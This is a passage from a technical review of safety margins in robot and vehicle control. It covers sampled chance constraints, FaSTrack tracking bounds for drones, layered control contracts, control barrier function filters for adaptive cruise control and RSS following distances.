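The formula for mᵢ requires Gaussian errors. When the errors are not Gaussian, or an obstacle moves in a complicated way, a planner can simulate many possible futures and count the collisions. Particle control does this, and its 8.5% result shows the danger of using too few samples. In *CC-VPSTO*, Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues (2025) calculate how much stricter the limit on collisions in the sample has to be.

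Suppose the permitted risk is 10% and the planner draws 100 futures. The obvious rule is to accept a plan that collides in at most 10 of them. But a plan with a true risk just above 10% passes that test roughly half the time, by luck. Brudermüller and colleagues lower the threshold to the largest number k for which such a plan would pass with a probability of at most 5%:

k = the largest whole number for which Pr(at most k collisions in N samples, at a true risk of 10%) ≤ 5%.

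The number of collisions follows a binomial distribution, which gives k = 4 for 100 samples and k = 84 for 1,000. The padding is the difference between k and the obvious threshold, and it falls from 6 percentage points to 1.6 as the sample grows. A faster computer can therefore reduce this kind of conservatism by running more samples, without a better sensor or controller.

*CC-VPSTO* tested the rule with 100,000 planning runs per setting, in which a robot had to get around an obstacle at an uncertain position. The plans had an average collision risk of 5.3% with 100 samples and 8.5% with 1,000. The risk exceeded 10% in 3.3% of the runs with 100 samples, but in 6.3% with 1,000, slightly more than the intended 5%.

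A likely reason is that the planner chooses its path using the same samples that it then counts. It tends to pick a path that happens to look safe on those samples, whereas the binomial formula assumes the path was chosen without them. Brudermüller and colleagues therefore call the method heuristic in general. The guarantee does hold if the planner tests the finished path on fresh samples. But if the planner keeps trying new paths after one fails, a bad path is more likely to pass eventually. They advise limiting the number of attempts and having a recovery controller ready.

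They also derived a formula for round robots and round obstacles that does not need the independence assumption. At a permitted risk of 25% with 1,000 samples, it allows collisions in 0.9% of the samples, compared with 22.7% under the binomial rule. At a permitted risk of 10%, it gives no usable threshold. Proving the risk limit without assuming independence therefore gives up nearly all the performance that the limit was supposed to allow.

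Frequent replanning makes a robot more cautious than its risk limit requires. In another set of simulations, the robot made a new plan four times a second, and each plan kept the risk over the next 5 seconds below the limit. The robot carried out only the first quarter of a second of each plan, so it was guarding against many collisions that it would have had time to avoid later. At a limit of 5%, it had no collisions. Brudermüller and colleagues suggest giving less weight to risks far in the future.

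They found a similar gap on a real robot arm that had to cross a conveyor belt while a box moved back and forth at random. The arm replanned three times a second with 100 samples, and made 70 crossings at each risk limit. Higher limits made the crossings faster, and collisions stayed rare even at very high limits. The arm collided less often at a limit of 20% than at 10%, so 70 crossings were too few to measure small differences.

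### When the limit is too loose or too strict

The union bound only slightly overestimates the total risk when failures at different steps are independent. Ten independent risks of 0.1% give a total of 0.996%, almost exactly the 1% that the bound assumes. But if the car is always off course at either all ten steps or none, the total is only 0.1%. A margin of 2.33σ at every step, instead of 3.09σ, would then be enough to meet a 1% limit.

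Real vehicles fall somewhere in between. A current that pushes the underwater vehicle too deep at one step probably still affects it 5 seconds later, and the union bound counts both steps. This may explain why the vehicle's real risk was 3.7% when its shares added up to 5%. Sampling can recover the difference, unlike moving the shares around, because Brudermüller and colleagues count each simulated future with a collision only once, however many steps are affected.

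An error in the noise model can do more harm than the union bound. If the true σ is 20% larger than the planner assumes, the bound on total risk in the ten-step example rises from 1% to about 5% with equal shares and 3.8% with unequal ones. The assumption that the noise is Gaussian matters too, because a margin of 3.72σ depends on the probability of events so rare that engineers seldom have enough data to check it.

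Renganathan and colleagues plan for the worst-case distribution, which requires a margin of σ · √((1 − δ)/δ). In the ten-step example, the margin is 31.6σ at every step with equal shares. With unequal shares, it is 14.7σ in the bends and 100σ elsewhere. A robot can keep such margins only if σ is tiny compared with the space around it.

Even these margins fail if σ is wrong. Renganathan and colleagues planned a path for a simulated robot with a total risk limit of 10% and then increased the noise. At the planned noise level, the robot had no collisions in 1,000 runs. At 100 times the planned standard deviation, it collided in 495 runs with Gaussian noise and in 551 with a heavier-tailed distribution. At about 316 times the planned standard deviation, it collided in every run. These are extreme errors, and the test does not show what smaller error the plan could have tolerated.

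The result also depends on who chooses Δ and what length of time it covers. The 5% limit for the underwater vehicle, presumably just a convenient value for comparing algorithms, covered 100 seconds of travel. A 20-hour mission contains 720 such stretches, so an operator who accepted a 5% risk on each one would almost certainly lose the vehicle. To keep the risk for the whole mission at 5%, the planner could allow each stretch only about 0.007% on average.

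*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) lets the user choose the risk limits and set different ones for different kinds of failure. In its example of a small passenger aircraft, the plan allows a 1% risk of missing a scenic area or the destination, but only a 0.0001% risk of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. This is more sensible than a single limit, because missing the view is a much smaller loss than flying into a storm. But passengers must still judge a probability of one in a million, and the people under the flight path have no say in the limits.

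### One budget for perception, planning and control

None of these planners divides its risk budget among perception, planning and control. Renganathan and colleagues come close, since their software combines all three layers under one limit for the whole plan, but they divide that limit equally among the time steps, and then among the obstacles and walls at each step. They leave a better division over time and space to future work. Perception error gets no share of its own and instead goes into σ, together with the robot's motion noise and the uncertainty about where the obstacles are. Vitus and Tomlin also put sensor noise into σ. Their optimiser can trade off the controller against the path, but it too assigns risk to constraints rather than layers.

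Combining the errors before assigning risk allows a smaller safety margin, as in the hospital door example. Suppose a robot's position estimate and its path tracking each have an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the permitted risk is 1%. If each layer receives 0.5% and sets its own margin, the two margins add up to about 26 cm. If the planner combines the errors and sets one margin for the full 1%, it needs about 16 cm.

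Separate shares of the risk would still let two teams work without knowing each other's errors. If those errors are correlated, the 26 cm margin still keeps the risk within 1%, but the 16 cm margin may not.

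## A quadrotor: slower flight in exchange for smaller margins

A planner can do without probabilities if it has a guaranteed bound on tracking error. It enlarges every obstacle by the bound and then plans as if the machine followed the path exactly. Engineers have long enlarged obstacles this way, but often by a guessed distance. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed how to calculate the distance for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors.

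A drone flying among unknown obstacles needs a new path whenever its sensors detect an obstacle, and planning with the full equations of motion takes too long. FaSTrack therefore uses two models. The planning model is a point that can change its velocity instantly. The tracking model describes the drone with ten variables, including its tilt, and accounts for wind. A real drone cannot turn a sharp corner as the point does, so the tracking error bound has to cover the difference between their paths.

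### A chase solved in advance

Herbert and colleagues treat the problem as a pursuit-evasion game, a mathematical model of a chase, in which the drone pursues the planned point. The drone's commands keep the distance between them small, while the point's velocity and the wind take whatever values make it large. This assumption makes the result valid for any path, although real planners are not designed to evade the drone. Engineers can do the calculation once, before the flight and without a map.

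Let r be the drone's state relative to the point, including its velocity and tilt, and let l(r) be the distance between them. The value function V gives the greatest distance that occurs in a chase starting from r, if both sides play as well as possible:

V(r) = max over planner and wind, min over drone commands, of [ max over t ≥ 0 of l(r(t)) ].

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which also finds the largest safe set, computes V on a grid of relative states. The smallest value of V corresponds to the tracking error bound.

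The guarantee holds because V is a maximum over all future times. A moment later, that maximum covers fewer times, so V cannot have risen if the drone has used its best commands. A drone that starts at the minimum of V therefore stays within the bound permanently, and a less adversarial planner or a weaker wind only makes this easier. If the drone is too slow to keep up with the point, V keeps growing and no permanent bound exists. In a longer paper, also called *FaSTrack*, Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) cover this case with a bound that grows over time and holds for a limited period.

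In flight, the drone reads the best command from a stored table. It needs that command only at the edge of the bound. Further inside, it can use any controller, such as one that saves energy.

### How speed sets the bound

The simplest version of the game has a solution on paper, as Fridovich-Keil, Herbert and colleagues (2017) note in *Planning, Fast and Slow*, a sequel to FaSTrack. Suppose the point moves along a line at up to b in either direction, the wind pushes the drone at up to w, and the drone can accelerate at up to a. The worst moment comes when the drone has matched the point's velocity and both the point and the wind reverse. The drone then has to change its velocity by 2(b + w), and the distance between the two shifts by 2(b + w)²/a before it has done so. If the drone starts at the limit on one side of the point, it ends at the limit on the other side, so the bound is half of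 that shift:

bound = (b + w)²/a.

Without wind, a drone that can accelerate at 1.5 m/s² has a bound of 0.17 m at 0.5 m/s and 2.7 m at 2 m/s, so flying four times as fast makes the margin sixteen times as large.

### The simulated quadrotor

Herbert and colleagues tested FaSTrack in simulation. Their planned point moved at up to 0.5 m/s in each dimension, the wind reached 0.1 m/s, and the commanded tilt was at most 10 degrees. The bound was 0.81 m in each direction, while the simple formula gives only 0.21 m for these numbers. Most of the difference probably comes from the time the drone takes to tilt, which the formula leaves out. With the larger bound, the drone can use only gaps at least 1.62 m wider than itself.

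The goal was 24 m from the start, and the drone detected obstacles only within 2 m. A standard planner, which builds paths from random points, made a new path whenever the drone detected another part of an obstacle. Each cycle of planning and control took about 25 milliseconds on a desktop computer, well within the 100 milliseconds between commands. The drone stayed inside the bound throughout, and the bound never touched an obstacle. A larger bound also requires sensors with a longer range. Herbert and colleagues calculate that the drone must see ahead at least twice the bound plus one planning step, or about 1.67 m here.

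Chen and colleagues repeated the test with slightly different settings and wind that always blew in the worst direction, and the error stayed below the bound of 0.9 m. They also simulated a car with random disturbances. Its error stayed below 0.05 while the optimal controller was in use, against a bound of 0.065. Almost a quarter of that margin went unused because neither the planner nor the disturbances behaved as badly as assumed in the game.

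FaSTrack puts the whole margin for wind into the tracking error bound and none into the planner. Chen and colleagues warn that a planner that also allows for disturbances may be needlessly conservative, since the bound already covers them. Perception gets no margin either, because the simulation gave the controller the drone's exact state.

The calculation before the flight took 12 hours for the quadrotor, even though the researchers could split its equations into three separate parts. It took 23 hours for the car, whose five variables they could not separate, and Chen and colleagues say the method can handle at most five. *Robust Tracking with Model Mismatch for Fast and Safe Planning* (2018) instead uses sum-of-squares programming, a way of proving inequalities between polynomials. According to Chen and colleagues, this technique can handle larger systems, but only those with polynomial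 equations, and it may not find the smallest bound.

### Switching between fast and slow planners

With a single planner, the drone has to keep the same margin in open space as between obstacles. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues therefore use several planners, each with its own top speed and margin. A program called the meta-planner builds a route from random points. For each new stretch, it tries the fastest planner first and switches to a slower one only if the faster one finds no clear path. It searches for a set time, then uses the quickest route it has found.

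Switching to a faster planner is always safe in the basic model because the large bound contains the small one. Switching to a slower planner is harder because the drone must already be inside the small bound when the slower planner takes over, and it must not hit anything on the way there. In some cases a machine has to leave the large bound first. For example, a car circling a point as tightly as it can steer must drive out of the circle before it can turn toward the centre.

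Fridovich-Keil and colleagues therefore calculate a switching safety bound, which covers every position the drone may pass through on its way from the large bound into the small one. If the next stretch needs a slower planner, the meta-planner rechecks that the previous stretch is clear of obstacles by at least this bound. If it isn't, the meta-planner drops the new point or slows the drone down even earlier.

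Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used a simpler quadrotor model with six variables, which reduced the advance calculation to 4 minutes and 15 seconds. For this model the switching bound equals the larger tracking error bound, so the check always succeeds, and their tests did not include the difficult case in which it can fail. In simulation, the drone left its bound near an obstacle when it used a standard controller, but stayed inside with the controller from the game. They then flew a small real quadrotor, a Crazyflie 2.0, which stayed well within its bounds even while switching planners. Motion-capture cameras measured its position about 235 times a second, so perception error was probably small. They did not compare flight times with those of a single planner, so their results do not show how much time switching saves.

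### A gap one metre wide

Suppose a drone with a radius of 0.2 m comes to a gap that is 1.0 m wide and 4 m long. Its fast planner flies at 2 m/s with a bound of 0.35 m, and its slow planner flies at 0.5 m/s with a bound of 0.10 m. (These bounds are illustrative. They are closer together than the formula would make them, because the formula lets the planned point reverse at full speed.) The widths the two planners need are

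fast: 2 × (0.2 + 0.35) = 1.10 m
slow: 2 × (0.2 + 0.10) = 0.60 m.

Only the slow planner can take the quadrotor through the gap, which takes 8 s. The fast planner has to go around, which takes 10 s if the detour is 20 m and 6 s if it is 12 m. The two routes take equally long when the detour is 16 m, so the gap is quicker only if the detour is longer than that.

The drone also has to slow down before the gap. If it flies the last metre of its approach with the slow planner, that metre takes 2 s instead of 0.5 s, and going through the gap is then only half a second faster than taking the 20 m detour.

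A drone with only the fast planner would have to take the detour every time, and if there were no detour, it would never arrive. With only the slow planner, it would get through the gap but need 200 s instead of 50 s for every 100 m of open space. The gap is 5 cm too narrow on each side for the fast planner. With a bound of 0.30 m, the fast planner could get the drone through in 2 s, so a slightly better controller could save 4 s where the detour is 12 m and 6 s where it is 20 m.

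### Smaller bounds at the same speed

Narrowing the range of velocities that the planner may command also reduces the bound, because b in the formula is half the width of that range. If the drone accelerates at 1.5 m/s² and there is no wind, a planner that may choose any velocity from −2 to 2 m/s has a bound of 2.7 m. If it may only choose between 1.5 and 2 m/s, the bound is about 0.04 m, although the drone can fly just as fast. But such a planner cannot stop the drone or turn it around.

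Schweidel, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Safe-by-Design Planner-Tracker Synthesis*, use limits of this kind to design the planner and the controller together. They restrict the planner's inputs, here the velocities it commands, and also how much those inputs may jump from one time step to the next. Their measure of tracking error depends on these inputs as well as on the planned position, so the controller can compare the drone's velocity with the commanded one. The design proceeds as follows:

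1. Choose limits for the planner.
2. Calculate a controller and a tracking error bound that hold under those limits.
3. Enlarge the planner's permitted region by the bound and check that the result lies inside the safe region.
4. If it does not, tighten the planner's limits and repeat.

*Optimization Based Planner Tracker Design for Safety Guarantees* (2019) replaces this trial and error with a search for the loosest planner limits that still pass the check.

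Correcting the machine's motion more often also reduces the margin the planner needs. In *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems*, Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot in a maze whose narrowest corridors were 0.75 wide (the paper gives no units). The planner updated once a second. When the tracking controller also updated once a second, the bound on tracking error was 0.83, and the planner had no permitted positions left. When the controller updated at least twice a second, the bound was at most 0.23, which left a strip at least 0.29 wide for the planned path in the narrowest corridors.

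With faster updates, the planner could command less acceleration. Stamouli and colleagues explain that they had optimised the controller only for a small bound, and they hope that other methods will restrict the planner less. They chose two updates a second, the lowest rate that made the task possible. In the simulated run, the robot left the planner's permitted region when the path changed direction, but it stayed inside the corridor, as the margin was meant to ensure. Its largest error came fairly close to the bound, so the robot used most of the margin.

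Their proof has gaps that matter in practice. It guarantees that the robot is in a safe position only at the planner's time steps, which are one second apart in this test. It also assumes that the system is linear, that there are no disturbances, and that the controller can measure the system's state directly.

### Contracts between layers

In all these designs, the planner relies on a distance that the controller guarantees, and the controller relies on the planner to respect certain limits. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) gives a general account of such arrangements, with a slow layer that makes decisions, a faster one that plans paths, and a very fast one that corrects the machine's motion.

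Matni and colleagues start with the single problem of finding commands that complete the mission and keep the machine within its safety limits. This problem is usually too hard to solve all at once, so they give each layer its own copy of the shared variables, such as the machine's position over time. If the copies had to match exactly, the layers would still form one problem. The researchers instead let the copies differ, so that each layer can solve its own part, and design the layers to keep the difference small. Tracking error is the difference between the planned position and the real one.

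One way to keep a quadrotor close to its planned path is to penalize paths that its controller would follow poorly. *Augmented Lagrangian Methods as Layered Control Architectures* (2023) describes a planner whose objective includes such a penalty. The penalty steers the planner away from sharp corners, but it does not by itself limit how far the quadrotor can stray from the path.

A contract does set such a limit. In *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures*, Mazo, Compton and colleagues (2024) define each layer's contract as what it assumes about its neighbours and what it guarantees in return. They prove that if every layer fulfils its contract and the model of the machine is correct, the whole system meets its specification, with an allowance for the detail lost between layers.

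The example is a wheeled vehicle that must keep returning to a base, visit other areas in between, and never enter a danger zone. The control layer guarantees that the vehicle stays within a distance δ of the straight lines between planned points. The planning layer shrinks every region by δ, limits how much the planned velocity may jump at each step, and guarantees that the vehicle reaches the next region within 30 steps. The decision layer may choose only moves that the planner can complete, so it needs no margin for tracking error.

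With a contract, only one layer has to include δ in its margin, and the teams building the other layers know that it does. A team can replace the controller as long as the new one guarantees the same δ. If the new δ is smaller, the planner can use narrower gaps. But a contract does not make δ small. A cautious control team could guarantee 0.35 m where 0.10 m would have been enough. The proof would still hold, but the drone would fly around gaps it could have used.

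### What remains open about uncertainty

Matni and colleagues leave out noise and model errors to keep their account simple. They say that handling such uncertainty systematically across the layers is an "important open problem."

FaSTrack already gave a partial answer in 2017, for two layers and a wind of known maximum strength. But its guarantee fails if the wind exceeds that maximum, and assuming a higher maximum makes the bound larger. In the simple formula, raising the maximum from 0.1 m/s to 0.5 m/s almost triples the bound for a drone that flies at 0.5 m/s. Schweidel and colleagues also include disturbances with fixed limits.

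Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the matter. Stamouli and colleagues leave a version with disturbances to future research. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026) extends the contract approach to the joint design of the planner's prediction model, the tracking controller and the time between planner updates. The aim is a machine that always stays safe and also completes its task, rather than one that is safe only because it stops. As with any such contract, the guarantee holds only within the limits the engineers assume.

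## Cruise control: a safety filter with an adjustable braking point

A car on adaptive cruise control holds the driver's set speed until it comes up behind a slower car. An engineer has to decide how close the car may get and how early it starts to slow down. In a safety filter built on a control barrier function, these are separate settings, and either can make the car too cautious.

FaSTrack enlarges obstacles before the planner chooses a path. A safety filter instead corrects the commands many times a second, without changing the plan. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada (2014) used cruise control as their example in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*.

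### From a following distance to a braking command

Their car has to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. This is an old rule of thumb: halve the speed in km/h and keep that many metres. Let D be the gap, v the car's own speed and v_L the speed of the car in front. The barrier function is

h = D − 1.8v,

and the safe set is every state where h is zero or more. The filter enforces a limit on how fast h may fall:

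dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here α is any increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the safe set, α(h) is large, so h can fall quickly. At the boundary, α(h) is zero, so h cannot fall, and a car that starts inside the set stays in it. According to *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026), engineers most often choose the linear function α(h) = γh, which leaves only γ to tune.

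If u is the car's acceleration and air resistance is left out, the rate of change of h is v_L − v − 1.8u. The condition then becomes a limit on acceleration:

u ≤ (v_L − v + γh) / 1.8.

The filter picks the u that meets this limit and minimises (u − u_des)², where u_des is the acceleration that the driver or the speed controller asks for. With a single command, the answer is simply the lower of u_des and the limit. With several commands, such as steering and braking together, the filter has to solve a quadratic program, which means minimising a squared quantity under linear limits. Computers do this quickly enough to repeat it at every control step. (Shields, the filters for machines with discrete actions, forbid actions instead of adjusting them.)

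Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s, 60 m behind a car travelling at 20 m/s. Then h is 15 m. With γ = 0.1 per second, the acceleration limit is −1.9 m/s², so the car must be braking. With γ = 0.5 per second, the limit is +1.4 m/s², so the driver may still accelerate.

Setting the limit to zero gives the gap at which a car travelling at constant speed has to begin braking:

D = 1.8v + (v − v_L)/γ.

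In the example, the filter starts braking at a gap of 95 m for γ = 0.1 and 55 m for γ = 0.5. At those points the car, at its current closing speed, would reach the boundary in 1/γ seconds, which is 10 seconds for γ = 0.1 and 2 seconds for γ = 0.5. Both cars end up 36 m behind the car in front at 20 m/s. Braking peaks at 0.34 m/s² for the early car and about 1 m/s² for the late one, which is still gentle. Starting 40 m earlier therefore gains little here, and on a busy road other drivers will probably move into the gap.

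### What the safe set assumes about the car in front

The formula for h does not include the car's braking limit. If the car reaches the boundary at 25 m/s behind a stationary car, it must decelerate at 25/1.8 = 13.9 m/s² to satisfy the filter, which is more than ordinary brakes can deliver. Engineers can prevent this by adding a braking distance, (v − v_L)²/(2a), to the required gap. With a deceleration of a = 5 m/s², the car must keep 107.5 m from the stationary car instead of 45 m. This calculation still relies on the car in front holding its speed.

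Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, dropped that assumption in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules it published in 2017. RSS asks what happens if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind first takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may even accelerate at a, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at no more than B. The smallest safe gap is

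d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_L²/(2B).

In this example, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The following car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 1 s response time, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². The required gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m, compared with 36 m under the 1.8-second rule. Lowering only the lead car's assumed braking to 6 m/s² reduces the gap to 48.2 m.

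| Speed of both cars | 1.8 s headway | RSS, lead brakes at 8 m/s² | RSS, lead brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 18 m | 22.8 m | 20.7 m |
| 20 m/s | 36 m | 56.5 m | 48.2 m |
| 30 m/s | 54 m | 102.8 m | 84.0 m |

The difference widens at higher speeds because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At 20 m/s, a lane of 5 m cars would carry about 1,170 cars an hour if every driver kept the RSS distance of 56.5 m, a third fewer than the 1,760 it carries with gaps of 36 m.

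The 1.8-second rule is not reckless, though. If the car behind can brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the RSS distance at 20 m/s falls to 36.3 m, almost the same as the 36 m the 1.8-second rule gives. The 20 m difference between the two rules therefore depends on whether an engineer may assume that the car can brake 2 m/s² harder. That assumption seems safe enough on a dry road but may not be on a wet one.

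RSS also doesn't restrict how the car approaches the boundary of the safe set. It constrains the car only once the gap has shrunk to the limit, so all of its caution is in the safe set itself.

### Tuning the approach

An engineer who wants the car to brake earlier can lengthen the headway or lower γ. At 25 m/s behind a car doing 20 m/s, a headway of 1.8 s with γ = 0.2 starts the braking at 70 m. So does a headway of 2.4 s with γ = 0.5. In other situations the two settings differ:

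| Car in front | Headway 1.8 s, γ = 0.2 | Headway 2.4 s, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s (steady following) | 45 m | 60 m |
| 20 m/s | 70 m | 70 m |
| 15 m/s | 95 m | 80 m |

The longer headway adds 15 m to the gap at all times. A low γ adds nothing while the cars travel at the same speed, and adds the most distance when the car closes in fast. A low γ seems the better choice for motorway traffic. But it offers no protection against a car in front that brakes suddenly from the same speed, which is the case RSS was written for. If one team chooses the RSS distance and another a low γ, each to be on the safe side, the car leaves extra distance for both.

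A car approaching a wall illustrates the effect of γ. If h is the distance d to the wall and the filter controls speed directly, the condition limits the speed to γd. This limit falls in proportion to the remaining distance, so the car never reaches the wall. Driving at the limit, the car takes ln(10)/γ seconds to get from 10 m to 1 m away, and the brakes have to supply a deceleration of γ times the speed, or γ²d.

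| γ (per second) | Speed limit at 10 m | Time from 10 m to 1 m | Deceleration at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 m/s | 23 s | 0.1 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 5 m/s | 4.6 s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1 | 10 m/s | 2.3 s | 10 m/s² |

With γ = 1, the filter may require more braking than the car can deliver. If the brakes can manage 8 m/s², the car can follow the speed limit only within 8 m of the wall, compared with 32 m for γ = 0.5. A car that braked at a steady 8 m/s², timed to stop at the wall, would cover the same 9 m in 1.1 s. So even the fastest setting in the table is only about half as fast as the brakes allow close to the wall, yet it requires too much braking farther out. Both problems come from using a linear α, which is the usual choice, and a curved α matched to the brakes avoids them.

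According to *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025), a high γ restricts the machine less but makes the filter "more myopic".

Real cars control acceleration rather than speed, and acceleration does not appear in the rate of change of d, so engineers apply the condition twice. The first application gives a new function, h₂ = γ₁d − v, and the second limits how fast h₂ may fall, with its own γ₂. This makes γ₁ part of the definition of the safe set, which contains only speeds up to γ₁d. The headway function already contains v, so it does not need the second application.

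### A tunable filter on an electric motor

Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, turn a safe set that engineers have already computed into a barrier function. They work at the engineering company Bosch, where a filter may have to run thousands of times a second. Their h is 1 at the centre of the set and 0 on its edge. Halfway out, where the set would have to shrink to half its size for the state to lie on its edge, h is 0.5. The filter then requires

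h(next step) ≥ (1 − s) · h(now).

With s = 1, the filter acts only when the next step would leave the safe set. With s = 0.2, the machine may use at most 20% of its remaining margin per step. Changing s doesn't change the set, so an engineer can make the filter more or less cautious without redoing the safety analysis.

The researchers tested the filter on a real motor, where it limited two electrical currents while the requested voltages jumped. Lower values of s made the filter intervene earlier and more smoothly. The filter had 150 microseconds per step and never needed more than 28.04. It was this fast because the researchers had solved the quadratic program in advance for all situations, which fell into 127 regions, so the motor's computer only had to look up the right one.

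A simulation of a car steering at 30 km/h used s = 0.05 and s = 0.1 with steps of 50 milliseconds. Because s applies per step, these values can't be compared directly with the 0.2 used on the motor, where the steps are much shorter. Converted to a continuous rate, s = 0.05 corresponds to a γ of about 1 per second, and the motor's 0.2 to about 1,500 per second. An engineer who changes the update rate therefore has to retune s to keep the braking point the same.

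In a third test, a simulated chain of five inverted pendulums started outside the safe set, and the filter steered it back in. To keep some control in reserve for this recovery, the filter has to treat a smaller set as safe. In this test, the set was scaled to 90% of the original in each dimension, which with ten state variables leaves 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the original volume. In the motor test, the system never left the safe set, so recovery has not yet been tested on hardware. The method also works only for linear systems with convex limits.

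### Barriers built from a backup manoeuvre

For most nonlinear machines, nobody has a ready-made safe set. Freire and Nicotra (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy*, start from a controller that can bring the machine to rest at a chosen point. They define h as the smallest margin that would occur at any future time if this backup controller took over now:

h = min over all τ ≥ 0 of (margin at time τ under the backup controller).

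If a car's backup manoeuvre is to brake at a constant rate a, the car is closest to the wall when it stops. This gives h = d − v²/(2a), the same formula as for the braking robot in the hospital corridor. For more complicated machines, a computer simulates the backup manoeuvre over a limited time and checks that it ends in a region known to be safe.

Earlier backup methods used one fixed manoeuvre. Freire and Nicotra also let the filter move the resting point, so the machine can stop at whichever point suits its current state. They applied the method to a simulated pendulum on a cart.

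The backup limits how permissive the filter can be. At 20 m/s, a backup that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop, while one that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m. A gentle backup therefore adds caution that an engineer tuning α will not see.

### When the filter makes things worse

A barrier function constrains only the quantities in h. Choi and colleagues show that a filter can keep h positive while other parts of the machine's state grow without limit, even when they would have stayed bounded without the filter. One example is a cart that balances an upright pole and must not cross a line on the floor. When the pole tips toward the line, the cart has to move the same way to keep it upright, but near the line the filter holds the cart back and the pole falls.

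Choi and colleagues give conditions that rule this out. Roughly, some allowed motion must always be able to steady the rest of the machine, even though the filter permits corrections in only one direction. One of their results also requires the smallest γ to be large enough. This requirement is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so the machine may still be stable with a lower γ. But an engineer who lowers γ for safety may lose the proof of stability.

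The standard guarantee also assumes that the machine starts inside the safe set. On a road, another driver can cut in and suddenly make h negative. Moon and colleagues simulated an object heading for a wall at 25 m/s, with a desired distance of 2 m. An ordinary second-order filter stopped the object when it started 9 m or 6 m from the wall. The object hit the wall when it started 4 m or 1 m away, even though the simulation put no limit on braking. At 4 m, it was still farther away than the desired 2 m, but it was moving too fast to be inside the safe set.

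Their "graceful" filter adds a second boundary at the wall itself. They rescale h to be 0 at the desired distance and −1 at the wall, and replace h in the condition with

h / (h + 1).

Near the desired distance, this expression nearly equals h. As h approaches −1, the expression goes to minus infinity, so the filter pushes back like a spring that stiffens as it is compressed. Moon and colleagues prove that an object starting between the two boundaries never reaches the wall. In simulation, the object stopped in time from both 4 m and 1 m.

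The proof holds only if the car can brake without limit. The peak deceleration was between 200 and 5,500 m/s², depending on the starting point and the tuning. No filter could have stopped a real car in time here. From 25 m/s, stopping within 4 m takes at least 78 m/s², even with steady braking, and a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 39 m.

The new term also makes the filter more cautious inside the safe set, because h/(h + 1) never exceeds 1. In the simpler version, which controls speed directly, Moon and colleagues use γ = 3. At 9 m from the wall, the ordinary condition allows 21 m/s and the graceful one allows 4.7 m/s. An engineer could raise γ to compensate, but this would make braking harsher near the desired distance.

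### The objection from racing

Every filter so far keeps the machine inside an invariant set, meaning a set of states that it never leaves if given the right commands. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) object that this penalises machines for operating at their limits. A racing car, for example, is fastest when its tyres are about to slide, which is near the edge of the safe set. There the filter interferes most and its model is least reliable.

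One proposal is to certify only a recovery mode, such as a controller that follows a slower line around the track. The method computes a tube of states around the recovery path from which this controller is sure to bring the machine back to the path. The fast controller needs no certificate and drives unchanged as long as the machine stays in the tube. A monitor predicts when the machine would leave the tube and switches to the recovery mode before then.

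The test used a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past an obstacle with an uncertain radius, between 0.66 and 0.80 m. Within each of the 20 trials, the obstacle and wind were the same for every method.

| Method | Flights without collision | Average time | Smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Backup barrier filter | 20 of 20 | 6.72 s | 0.227 m |
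| Recoverability | 20 of 20 | 5.21 s | 0.146 m |

The first row is weak evidence about invariance. The researchers had set the ordinary filter to avoid a ball of radius 0.30 m, less than half the size of the real obstacle. Berrueta and colleagues acknowledge that it collided because its safe set was wrong. They gave the other two methods an upper bound of 0.80 m on the obstacle's size. Without a run that gives the ordinary filter the same bound, nobody can tell how it would have compared.

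The comparison with the backup filter is fairer, since both methods used the same fast controller and the same recovery controller. The backup filter blends their commands, whereas the recoverability monitor switches once from one to the other. Switching took 22.5% less time on average, partly because it passed closer to the obstacle. The test covered only one setting of the backup filter, and a higher γ might have narrowed the difference.

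It is also unclear how much of the saving came from flying aggressively. The tube let the drone deviate at most 0.08 m from the recovery path, so the drone could follow the fast plan only while the two paths nearly coincided. The recovery controller probably flew much of the route. If so, the result is mainly evidence that a drone does better following one sensible plan than a blend of two.

In the more impressive hardware test, a full-size racing car drove for 30 minutes in the rain at up to 20 m/s, with the fast controller on an aggressive line. The monitor switched to the recovery mode eight times, and each time the car returned to the slower line. The median of a combined measure of sideways error and its rate of change fell from 0.38 before the switch to 0.04 afterwards. Berrueta and colleagues report no results for other methods on the car, so the test shows that recovery works on a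 wet track but not that a filter would have been slower or less safe.

Defenders of invariance can fairly reply that the recovery tube is itself an invariant set. Berrueta and colleagues prove that a machine in recovery mode never leaves the tube, provided disturbances stay within a limit, and they acknowledge that they have moved the invariance requirement from the fast controller to the recovery mode. Because the tube is invariant, it can never be larger than the largest invariant set. In a two-variable example where they could calculate both exactly, the tube covered 82.9% of that set. A filter using the largest invariant set, with s = 1, would also let the fast controller run in the remaining 17%.

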